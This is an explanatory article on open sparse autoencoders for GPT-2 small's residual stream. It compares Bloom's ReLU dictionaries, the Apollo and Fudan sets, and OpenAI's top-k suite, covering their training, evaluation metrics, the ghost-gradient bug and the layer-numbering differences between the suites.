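# Open sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, layer by layer

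## What does a sparse autoencoder do with GPT-2 small's residual stream?

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI published in 2019. Current systems are far more capable, but it is still a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. One of the field's main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, a second, much simpler network that rewrites an internal state of the model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released a dictionary for every layer of the model with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues released a wider suite from OpenAI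 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Anyone can browse both, direction by direction, on the *GPT2-Small* page of Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of language models.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum then passes through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The attention layer and the MLP each compute 768 new numbers and add them to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream.

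The model uses the last total to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. Its loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Bloom puts GPT-2 small's average loss at about 3.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.3, or one in 27.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, write the residual stream as a sum. After block 5, counting from 0, it has 14 terms: the token embedding, the position embedding, six attention outputs and six MLP outputs. Later blocks receive what earlier blocks computed only through the stream. This makes it an attractive place to train a dictionary, since one vector per token holds the accumulated result of everything upstream.

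Interpreting that vector one coordinate at a time works badly. Every matrix that reads the stream takes weighted sums over all 768 coordinates, so a direction that mixes hundreds of them can represent a property as well as a single coordinate can, and there is little reason for a property to sit on just one. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) also cites earlier findings of outlier dimensions in transformer activations, which stretch the data far more in some directions than in others.

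Gao and colleagues compared single latents (hidden units of an SAE) with single coordinates of the residual stream on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic regression to each latent and kept the best one. The best latents predicted the labels substantially better than single coordinates did. However, an SAE has far more latents to choose from than the stream's 768 coordinates. They also acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

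### Superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Ge and colleagues attribute most polysemanticity to superposition. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the model uses many more directions than the space has dimensions.

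Superposition is possible because a 768-dimensional space, though it holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, which puts them within about two degrees of perpendicular. Because they aren't exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. If 65 features of equal strength are present on a token, the other 64 together disturb the reading of any one of them by roughly √64 × 0.036 ≈ 0.29 of its own strength. If 24,576 were present at once, the disturbance would be more than five times the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at a time, an assumption built into sparse autoencoders.

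The idea that SAEs recover GPT-2's true features is still a hypothesis. Braun and colleagues cite work in which SAEs did recover the true features of toy models, but the experimenters knew those features in advance, and nobody knows GPT-2's. It therefore helps to distinguish a "latent" (a unit of the dictionary) from a "feature" (a property in the model), although many of the sources, including Bloom's post, use "feature" for both.

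### Encoder, decoder and loss

For a stream vector x and a dictionary with n latents, the standard form is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b, which is near the centre of the data, and takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of W_enc. It then adds each latent's offset from b_enc and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The output z is a list of n activations, most of them zero, where n is the dictionary's width. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, by that latent's activation, then sums the products and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂. At Bloom's width of 24,576 (32 × 768), the two matrices contain about 37.7 million numbers. Braun and colleagues don't subtract b in the encoder, which makes no difference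 in principle because b_enc can absorb the constant W_enc b.

Training adjusts all of these numbers, while the language model itself stays frozen, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activations times a constant λ. Without it, a wide dictionary could copy x by combining hundreds of latents, and nobody would learn anything from the combination. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the loss uses the sum instead. The penalty also requires decoder directions of fixed length (one, for Braun and colleagues). Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

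A version with two dimensions and three latents fits on paper. Let b = (1, 1). Let the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), let the encoder use the same three vectors as its rows, and let every offset in b_enc be −0.06. Take x = (−0.3, −0.6). Subtracting b leaves (−1.3, −1.6), and the encoder computes:

- latent 1: −1.3 − 0.06 = −1.36, which ReLU sets to 0
- latent 2: −1.6 − 0.06 = −1.66, which ReLU sets to 0
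- latent 3: (−0.6)(−1.3) + (−0.8)(−1.6) − 0.06 = 2.00

So z = (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8) + (1, 1) = (−0.2, −0.6). The reconstruction misses x by 0.1 in the first coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.12, the loss is 0.01 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.25.

Some of that error comes from the penalty. An activation of 2.06 would have cut the squared error to 0.0064 but raised the total loss to 0.2536. When a single latent of unit length is active, the activation that minimizes the loss is the plain projection minus λ/2, here 2.06 − 0.06. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage as one of the defects of the ‖z‖₁ penalty. Their top-k rule doesn't use the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

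The same miniature shows interference. Suppose the properties behind d₁ and d₃ occur together, each at strength 1, so that x = b + d₁ + d₃ = (1.4, 0.2). The two directions point partly against each other, and latents 1 and 3 both come out at 0.34 instead of 1. The reconstruction is (1.136, 0.728), and the squared error rises to 0.35. In 768 dimensions, two directions can overlap much less than this.

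### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The first toy input activates one latent and the second activates two, so L0 = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Bloom's dictionary for layer 8 has an L0 of 65.47.

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always returning the average vector. Over the two toy inputs, the mean squared error is 0.179 and the variance around their mean is 0.8825, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.179/0.8825 ≈ 80%. Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, 0.20 in this case, as normalised mean squared error. If the mean is not subtracted, the same toy reconstruction scores 85%. A commenter on Bloom's post noticed that his code had omitted this subtraction. Bloom recomputed the figure for the two layers that the commenter had checked and found values very close to his original ones, so the omission seems to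 have made little difference there.

A dictionary can explain much of the variance at a low L0 and still not be a good one. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but it would reveal no structure.

The loss increase tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses to predict the next token. The experimenter runs GPT-2 on ordinary text, replaces the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction, runs the remaining blocks, and records how much the next-token loss rises. For layer 8, Bloom reports a loss of 3.45 with the replacement and 3.3 without, an increase of 0.15, so the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 14% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). Bloom gives the original loss to only one decimal place, so the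 second decimal of the difference is unreliable. The baseline also depends on the text, so raw losses from different groups are not comparable. Braun and colleagues, for example, measured 3.139 for the unaltered model on their own evaluation set.

Some sources convert the loss increase into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss with the whole stream set to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. In *Jbloom's workspace*, the public log of a later experiment by Bloom, the score is 97.8% for a dictionary of width 24,576 at the same position, with a zeroed-stream loss of 11.28. Even at that score, the remaining 2.2% of the distance from 11.28 to the intact model's 3.3 is a loss increase of about 0.18. Gao and colleagues object to the score because zeroing the stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

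A dead latent never fires over a large sample of tokens. In Bloom's layer 0 dictionary, 80.0% of the 24,576 latents are alive, so about 4,915 are dead. The count depends on the sample. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, while Braun and colleagues use 500,000. A latent that has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, would have a 61% chance of being counted as dead on the shorter test (e^−0.5) and almost no chance on the longer one (e^−10).

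Dense latents, by contrast, fire on a large share of tokens. Bloom mentions one in 100 and one in 10 as thresholds. A latent that fires on 250 of 10,000 tokens has a density of 2.5%, so it is dense by the first threshold but not the second. The average density in a dictionary is L0 divided by width, which at layer 8 is 65.47/24,576, or one token in 375.

### Why layer numbers differ by one

Within a block there are several places to read the stream, and TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, has a name for each. The stream as it enters a block is resid_pre. After the block has added its attention output it is resid_mid, and after the MLP output it is resid_post. Blocks count from 0 to 11. In symbols:

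resid_mid(i) = resid_pre(i) + attention output(i)

resid_post(i) = resid_mid(i) + MLP output(i)

resid_pre(i + 1) = resid_post(i)

The last line holds because the residual stream doesn't change between blocks. Each block normalises only a copy of the stream, so resid_post of block 5 and resid_pre of block 6 are the same 768 numbers.

The two main suites take the residual stream from different ends of each block, Bloom's from the start and OpenAI's from the end. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, for Bloom's layer 0, lists resid_pre of block 0, which is the embeddings before any block has run. Its *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* page, for OpenAI's layer 0, lists resid_post of the same block. Bloom's layer 6 therefore matches OpenAI's layer 5, and comparing "layer 8" in both suites means comparing vectors one block apart. OpenAI's own numbering fits this reading, because Gao and colleagues describe layer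 8 as three-quarters of the way through the model, and resid_post of block 8 comes after nine of the twelve blocks.

Under this rule, only the two ends of the model lack a matching pair of dictionaries. OpenAI's suite has no dictionary for the bare embeddings. Bloom's twelve announced dictionaries stop before the last block, though his training log, titled *Jbloom's workspace*, includes a thirteenth run at resid_post of block 11. Liu and Han warn that at this last position the usual Hugging Face interface to GPT-2 returns the vector after the model's final normalisation, so they had to fetch the raw block output to stay consistent with the other layers.

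### The public releases

Neuronpedia hosts four SAE releases for the residual stream, and the table adds an undated set available to anyone on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neuronpedia's list gained *ICA Lens* in 2026. Its directions also come from the stream at every layer, but Liu and Han found them with independent component analysis, an older statistical method, rather than an SAE. Context length is the longest stretch of text used at once during training, so a dictionary with a context of 64 was never trained on a token with more than 63 others before it. For the Apollo Research dictionaries, the table uses the context length of 1,024 given in the paper by Braun and colleagues, although Neuronpedia's *6-RES_SCL-AJT* page lists 128. OpenAI's suite also covers resid_mid, according to the usage notes supplied with its code.

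| Release | Date | Blocks and position | Width | Activation rule | Training context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | February 2024 | resid_pre 0–11, plus a run at resid_post 11 | 24,576 | ReLU | 128 |
| Braun and colleagues (Apollo Research) | May 2024 | resid_pre 2, 6 and 10 | 46,080 | ReLU | 1,024 |
| Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) | June 2024 | resid_post 0–11; also resid_mid | 32,768 and 131,072 | Top-k | 64 |
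| Bloom, feature splitting | July 2024 | resid_pre 8 | Eight widths, doubling from 768 to 98,304 | ReLU | 128 |
| Set on Hugging Face | Not stated | resid_pre 0–11 | Given in each file name | Not stated | Not stated |

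## How were the community ReLU dictionaries trained?

Bloom trained his twelve dictionaries one at a time, with the same settings at every layer. He ran GPT-2 small over OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in stretches of 128 tokens, and trained each dictionary on the resid_pre vectors of 300 million tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the L1 coefficient λ, which multiplies the sparsity penalty, was 8 × 10⁻⁵. This λ is much smaller than the 0.12 in the toy example, partly because the code averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates instead of summing it, as a commenter on Bloom's post noticed. With a summed error, the equivalent coefficient would be 768 times larger, or about 0.06.

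Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so a batch drawn from only a few passages would be unrepresentative. Bloom therefore kept a shuffled buffer of about 500,000 vectors and refilled it whenever training had used half of them. He took this method from Neel Nanda, one of his two mentors on the project. The settings in his training log imply that the buffer held vectors from 4,096 stretches of text and each training batch held 4,096 vectors, so a batch had on average one vector from each stretch. OpenWebText has far more than 300 million tokens, and Bloom never used the same vector twice.

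Each run took between 2 hours 27 minutes (layer 4) and 3 hours 39 minutes (layer 10), and all twelve took about 35 hours in total. Bloom had estimated that an earlier 20-hour run on an A6000 graphics card cost about $10. At that rate, all twelve runs would have cost less than $20.

Bloom halved the L1 coefficient to 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the thirteenth run in the log, which was at the end of the network. The card for his original release, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, mentions only twelve dictionaries. He later uploaded the weights again as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* so that people could load them without his old code, and Neuronpedia takes its layer 0 dictionary from that copy. Bloom certainly trained the thirteenth dictionary, but the reformatted release may not include it.

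### Ghost gradients

A latent is dead if its input to the ReLU is negative on every token. Its output is then always zero, and a small change to its weights leaves the output at zero, so gradient descent doesn't update those weights. Bloom used to resample dead latents, giving them all new starting weights at three points during a run. The loss jumped each time and took a while to settle. Training a dictionary of about 50,000 latents took 1 billion tokens and 20 hours.

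The new dictionaries had half as many latents and trained on 30% as many tokens. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so these cuts alone should make a run about 6.7 times shorter, or 3 hours. Bloom says that ghost gradients, a learning-rate warm-up and a better starting value for the decoder bias made the cuts possible.

Ghost gradients come from the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin of preliminary results from the AI company's interpretability team. They are the gradients of an extra loss term, which the training code computes as follows:

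1. Run the dictionary as usual and keep the residual x − x̂, the part of the vector that the reconstruction missed.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, using the exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the residual.
4. Take the squared error between the scaled output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error.
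6. Add it to the loss.

Gradient descent treats the scale factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants. The exponential function is positive and increasing everywhere, so a dead latent gets a nonzero gradient even when its input is far below zero. Because the output in step 3 is too short for its target, this gradient tends to push the input up until the latent fires again. It also steers the latent towards something the dictionary was failing to reconstruct. Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. Bloom waited 5,000 training steps, or about 20 million tokens.

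At layer 8, the last logged loss was 0.0332, made up of 0.0099 from the reconstruction error, 0.0099 from the ghost term (step 5 makes these two equal) and 0.0134 from the sparsity penalty. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report that accompanies the post, mentions "very strange oscillations" in the loss with ghost gradients switched on, though Bloom saw no harm to the finished dictionaries.

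### The bug

Within a day of the release, a reader told Bloom that his ghost gradients contained an error. In step 2, his code computed exp(ReLU(h)) instead of exp(h), where h is the latent's input. For a dead latent with h = −2, the correct formula gives e⁻² ≈ 0.14, with a slope of the same size. The faulty one gives e⁰ = 1 with a slope of zero, as it does for every negative h. The ghost term therefore gave no gradient to the encoder weights of dead latents, which determine when those latents fire. Their decoder directions could still change, but a decoder direction doesn't affect the reconstruction unless its latent fires.

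Bloom then ran ablations, which are comparison runs that change one part of the training setup at a time. He concluded that the later layers had few dead latents because he had reduced the width of their dictionaries. He had done this after he thought ghost gradients were working, and the smaller width hid the error. Once the error was corrected, ghost gradients reduced the number of dead latents further. The dictionaries released with the post were trained with the faulty code, but Bloom still judged them "quite good".

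Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In its February update, the team disclosed a different bug, which had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss slightly worse, and the team admitted that it didn't understand well when or why ghost gradients help. They had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. By the March update, other training changes had made several of the team's earlier improvements redundant. In April, Anthropic was training without ghost gradients or resampling, and fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end.

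### Warm-up and the decoder bias

A learning-rate warm-up starts training with small updates and gradually raises them to full size. Bloom's took 5,000 steps, or about 7% of the run. Early in training, the latents don't yet represent anything useful, and large updates can push some of them below zero on every token. Arthur Conmy, Bloom's other mentor, had found that a warm-up keeps many of these latents alive. The warm-up also helped during the first 5,000 steps, when no latent could yet count as dead and so qualify for ghost gradients. Bloom hadn't tested the warm-up with ghost gradients. He relied on earlier runs, where it had made a fairly large difference to how often latents fired. Since the ghost gradients in the released set were broken, the warm-up may have contributed more to keeping latents alive than he supposed.

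Third, Bloom initialized b, the vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values hardly move this point. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, while the mean is 22. If b starts far from the centre of the data, all the vectors share a large common part after the subtraction, and the dictionary can rebuild that part with dense latents, which fire on almost every input. According to Bloom, dense latents had given some of his earlier runs deceptively good statistics.

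In several of Bloom's dictionaries, the final b was closer to the geometric median of about 250,000 sampled activations than the mean of those activations was. This makes the geometric median a sensible starting value for b. But Bloom suspected that starting at the mean worked just as well, and four of his later runs at layer 3 start b there.

Only the warm-up clearly appears in later recipes. Anthropic's April 2024 setup starts both bias vectors at zero and raises λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. As of April 2026, Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the open-source library SAELens, warms up both the learning rate and the L1 coefficient. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues revised Anthropic's recipe again in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* (January 2025), though they hadn't tested all of their choices separately. Anyone training a new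 dictionary for GPT-2 small would do better to start from one of these recipes than from Bloom's settings.

### Two other community sets

Each dictionary in the undated set on Hugging Face was trained with Nanda's open-source code on 1 billion OpenWebText tokens, more than three times Bloom's number. The set covers the MLP outputs as well as resid_pre. Its description gives no figures for sparsity or reconstruction, so a user would have to measure both before comparing it with Bloom's set.

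The other set comes from Ge and colleagues at Fudan University, who trained dictionaries for a study of circuits, 24 of them on the residual stream, with one at resid_pre and one at resid_mid of every block. They used the same width, learning rate and L1 coefficient as Bloom, and also used ghost gradients. They trained on 1 billion tokens in sequences of 256, which took 20 hours per dictionary on an A100, a much faster card than the A6000. They left out the vector b to keep their circuit analysis simple, and rescaled every input vector to a length of √768 ≈ 27.7.

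After training, they pruned the dictionaries. They removed any latent that met one of three conditions:

- Its decoder direction was shorter than 0.99. Training capped the length at 1, and they expected a useful latent to grow to the cap.
- Its activation never reached 1. They found that such latents fired in unrelated situations.
- It fired on fewer than one token in a million. They considered such latents too tied to particular tokens in particular contexts to be worth keeping.

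The last rule is a choice about what counts as a feature. A latent for a rare name could have a clear meaning and still fail this rule, so the pruned set is a poor place to look for rare features.

Ge and colleagues then corrected for the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder and a scale factor for the activations on reconstruction error alone. Freezing the encoder keeps the same latents active on each token, and the extra training can also repair some of the damage from pruning.

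### Why L0 rises with depth

In both sets, deeper layers need more active latents per token. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of activations in the table.

| Layer (resid_pre) | L0, Bloom | Sum of activations, Bloom | L0, Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 4.58 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 41.04 | 21.96 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 51.88 | 28.18 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 74.96 | 38.22 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 90.23 | 49.19 |
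| 5 | 43.61 | 108.59 | 60.34 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 136.07 | 70.06 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 138.05 | 79.91 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 167.35 | 89.37 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 198.42 | 100.68 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 215.11 | 115.35 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 270.13 | 120.86 |

The summary at the top of Bloom's post gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the table in the post lists 12.24. The 5 may be the sum of activations, 4.58, rounded and reported as L0 by mistake.

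Bloom accepted higher L0 values than he had once thought ideal because he still found interpretable latents in spot checks. A commenter who had worked with Nanda on a circuit offered some support, reporting that a dictionary with an L0 of 50, cut down to its ten strongest latents, did better on their task than one trained to an L0 of 10.

The training report suggests that L0 rises because more features are present in later layers. But Bloom's post also includes Georg Lang's objection that residual stream vectors get longer with depth, so a fixed λ may encourage sparsity less strongly in later layers.

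To see when this happens, suppose that one layer's vectors are exact copies of another's, stretched by a factor α. If the dictionary stretches its activations to match, the sum of activations S grows by α and the squared error E by α². What happens to the balance between them depends on how the code scales the error:

| Error term in the loss | Loss after stretching | λ acts like | Effect on L0 if α > 1 |
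|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | α²E + λαS | λ/α | Rises |
| Divided by the variance V | E/V + λαS | λα | Falls |
| Divided by the vector's length s | αE/s + λαS | λ | None |

The length s is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates after the mean is subtracted. If the vectors were ten times longer, Bloom's λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵ would act like 8 × 10⁻⁶ with the plain error and like 8 × 10⁻⁴ with the error divided by the variance, but its effect would not change with the error divided by s.

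Lang's objection assumes the plain error. One commenter thought the code divided by the variance and concluded the opposite, that the penalty gets stronger in later layers. Another quoted the line of code, which divides by the length, and asked why the square root was there. Bloom may have changed the code between the training runs and that comment, but the figures in his log provide a check.

From layer 0 to layer 11, the logged error grows by a factor of about 330. The share of unexplained variance grows only by a factor of 8, from 0.85% to 6.70%. If the code had divided the error by the variance, the two would have grown by roughly the same factor.

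The plain error doesn't fit either. At layer 11, the logged error is 0.0192 per coordinate. If that were 6.70% of the plain variance, a typical vector would have a length of about 15, since √(0.0192 × 768/0.067) ≈ 14.8. But the activations on a token add up to about 270, spread over some 59 latents. If their decoder directions are roughly perpendicular, the vector's length must be at least 270/√59 ≈ 35. If the error was instead divided by the vector's length, the same figures give a length of about 220, which is compatible with the activations. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages, but it agrees with the quoted line. Bloom's code very probably divided by the length, so Lang's mechanism can't explain the rise in this set.

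Between layers 1 and 9, the number of active latents grows almost fivefold, while the average activation of an active latent stays between 2.4 and 2.9. With this loss, a stretched copy of layer 1 would use the same number of latents, each firing more strongly, so the activations themselves also change in some other way.

Even without the code, we can tell that the later streams are harder to rebuild from a few latents, at least with a ReLU dictionary of this width. From layer 0 to layer 9, L0 rises and the variance explained falls at every step, the latter from 99.15% to 92.05%. A change in the penalty's strength can't explain both, because weakening it makes a dictionary use more latents but reconstruct better. More features may be present at once in the later layers, or 24,576 latents may be too few for them. Bloom suggested training larger dictionaries there.

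Ge and colleagues' results also count against a pure scaling effect. All their input vectors have the same length, and L0 still climbs from 6.89 to 120.86. The comparison isn't perfect, because equal length doesn't guarantee equal variance from token to token.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* tests the scaling problem directly, although on GPT-2's MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. With ordinary dictionaries, layers whose input vectors had larger norms tended to have larger latent activations. A modified design that keeps every activation between 0 and 1 removed that correlation. Activations still differed between layers, rising through the early layers and falling towards the end. The author guesses, without having tested it, that the middle layers hold more blended information, while the first and last layers stay closer to individual tokens.

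The drop in Bloom's L0 at layer 10 is harder to attribute to GPT-2. The table has only one Bloom run per layer, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. A later run at layer 8 with the same width and settings had a 14% lower sum of activations and a 14% higher error than the original. The ghost term had fallen to zero by the end of that run but was still active at the end of the original. Among the twelve released dictionaries, only the one for layer 10 finished with a ghost term of zero, and that is where L0 falls from 71.10 to 53.79. The ghost term can't fully explain the drop, because L0 is still low at layer 11, where the term was active. But in the Fudan set, L0 at resid_pre keeps rising through both layers, so at least part of the drop probably comes from Bloom's training runs.

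## How do OpenAI's top-k dictionaries differ?

With an L1 penalty, nobody can choose L0 in advance. Bloom's single coefficient gave L0 values between 12 and 71. Gao and colleagues set the number directly, with an encoder that keeps only the k largest values on each token:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

The decoder works as in Bloom's dictionaries. The main training loss is just the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

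Suppose a dictionary has five latents, k is 2, and the encoder computes these values on two tokens:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Top-k keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 3.0 and 0.4 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 and 2.2 |

ReLU would keep four latents on token A and all five on token B. An L1 penalty removes small values by pushing activations down during training, but it pushes as hard on the 3.0 as on the 0.2, because the slope of λz is λ whatever the size of z. Top-k doesn't need the penalty because at most two latents can be active, regardless of the weights.

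OpenAI's code also applies ReLU, so a token with fewer than k positive values would have fewer than k active latents. This rarely matters, because the k largest values are almost always positive for a reasonable k. Without the penalty, decoder directions don't need a fixed length, but Gao and colleagues still rescale them to length one after each step because this slightly improves reconstruction.

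### Shrinkage and the refinement test

The downward push on large values causes activation shrinkage, which lowered latent 3 from 2.06 to 2.00 in the first section's two-dimensional example. A top-k version of that example with k = 1 and no offsets returns the full 2.06.

In a real dictionary nobody knows the right activations in advance, so Gao and colleagues look for shrinkage with a refinement test:

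1. Run the encoder and record which latents are active on each token.
2. Freeze that selection and the decoder.
3. Search for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimise the squared error.
4. Compare the new activations with the encoder's.

Activations in ReLU dictionaries grew on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. Activations in top-k dictionaries changed less and did not tend to grow.

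Top-k activations can still be wrong because active latents interfere with one another. This interference can raise or lower activations, whereas shrinkage only lowers them. In the miniature, the directions of latents 1 and 3 have a cosine of −0.6, so when their properties occur together at strength 1, the encoder without offsets gives 0.4 for each. Refinement would raise both to 1. If the cosine were +0.6, the encoder would give 1.6 for each and refinement would lower both.

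Refinement noticeably improved reconstruction error and next-token loss for both kinds of dictionary, but the refined ReLU dictionaries still did worse than top-k. Shrinkage therefore explains only part of their disadvantage. The rest must come from which latents fire and the directions they add, both of which the test holds fixed. A correction applied after training with the encoder frozen, like the one by Ge and colleagues, can't change which latents fire.

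### Keeping latents alive

A top-k latent can be dead even if its value is often positive, because k other latents may always have higher values. Latent 5, for example, has a value of 0.6 on token B and still isn't selected. In tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of the latents died when Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent it.

Their main remedies are an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK, and a particular way of initialising the encoder. AuxK starts from the residual e = x − x̂. Among the dead latents, it takes the k_aux with the largest values on the current token and decodes them into an estimate ê of the residual. For GPT-2 small, k_aux is 512. The full loss is

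‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is usually 1/32. As with ghost gradients, dead latents learn to rebuild what the live ones miss. But AuxK uses the latents' own values instead of exponentials, and only some of the dead latents at a time. It adds about 10% to the cost of training, because the encoder has already computed the values it needs.

Gao and colleagues initialise the decoder with random directions and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose, up to a scale factor, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out pointing the same way. Each latent therefore initially responds to vectors that its own direction can help rebuild. If the two directions were random and unrelated, a latent would often fire where its output only added error. The encoder and decoder weights then train separately. In a test with 131,072 latents and k = 32, this initialisation also improved reconstruction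 substantially.

The rest of the training setup also differs from Bloom's. Most runs used batches of 131,072 tokens, 32 times as many as his, with a constant learning rate and no warm-up. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights, which made the results slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would therefore need about 2.3 times as many tokens as one of 32,768 (4^0.6 ≈ 2.3).

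### Normalised inputs

Gao and colleagues subtract the average of a stream vector's 768 coordinates from each coordinate, then scale the result to length one before encoding it. For example, the four-coordinate vector (5, 1, 3, −1) has an average of 2, so subtraction gives (3, −1, 1, −3). Dividing by the length of that result, 4.47, gives (0.67, −0.22, 0.22, −0.67).

Scaling the vectors matters because the vector at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others at most of GPT-2's layers. With raw vectors, an error of the same relative size would count more than a hundred times as much there. GPT-2's blocks also normalise the stream before using it, so the scaled vector is close to what they use. But a reconstruction needs its original mean and length restored before it can replace the stream. In the example code in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder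 returns an extra object, presumably containing the mean and length, which the decoder takes as input.

Neuronpedia's dashboards for the layer 8 dictionary use passages of 128 tokens, but the dictionary was trained on passages of 64, so the second half of each dashboard passage is at positions that did not occur in training.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI announced the suite on 6 June 2024 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). Most of the announcement is about a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4, which the public can only browse. The dictionaries that people can download are for GPT-2 small, and OpenAI's code has names for five positions in each block:

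| OpenAI's name | TransformerLens's name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| resid_delta_attn | attn_out | Attention output |
| resid_post_attn | resid_mid | Residual stream after attention |
| mlp_post_act | mlp.hook_post | Hidden neurons of the MLP |
| resid_delta_mlp | mlp_out | MLP output |
| resid_post_mlp | resid_post | Residual stream after the MLP |

Only resid_post_attn and resid_post_mlp are positions in the residual stream. Each of the 12 blocks has dictionaries at both positions in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072, for a total of 48.

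Bloom reformatted the files for SAELens. He uploaded one set, *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-resid-mid-SAEs* (2024), on 18 July. To load a dictionary, a user gives a release name and a position in the model, such as "gpt2-small-resid-post-v5-32k" and "blocks.11.hook_resid_post", the example on the Hugging Face model card.

Neuronpedia lists the architecture of these dictionaries as "standard" and gives the activation function, "topk", on a separate line. If someone missed that line and loaded the weights with a plain ReLU, every latent with a positive value would contribute to the reconstruction. Like Bloom's code, OpenAI's example code calculates a "normalized_mse" without subtracting the average vector, so its figure will usually look better than the paper's.

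The released files most likely use k = 32, but neither the paper nor Neuronpedia's configuration listings include the value. Gao and colleagues used k = 32 and 32,768 latents, the smaller width in the release, when they compared layers. They also used k = 32 for a 131,072-latent GPT-2 dictionary in which they looked for safety-relevant latents. A user can check the value by encoding ordinary text and counting the nonzero latents on each token. At k = 32, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024 in the narrower dictionaries and one in 4,096 in the wider ones.

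Most of the paper's GPT-2 results come from other dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues trained for research at resid_post of block 8. They chose this layer after early dictionaries for the last layer turned out qualitatively worse. The research dictionaries range in width from 2,048 to about 2 million, with k up to 512. The comparisons below are therefore good evidence about the top-k method at layer 8, but weaker evidence about a released dictionary for, say, layer 2.

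### Top-k against other activation rules

Gao and colleagues compared top-k with three other rules at layer 8. They tried a range of settings for each:

| Rule | Treatment of shrinkage | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 5 L1 coefficients, 4 learning rates, 2 resampling intervals |
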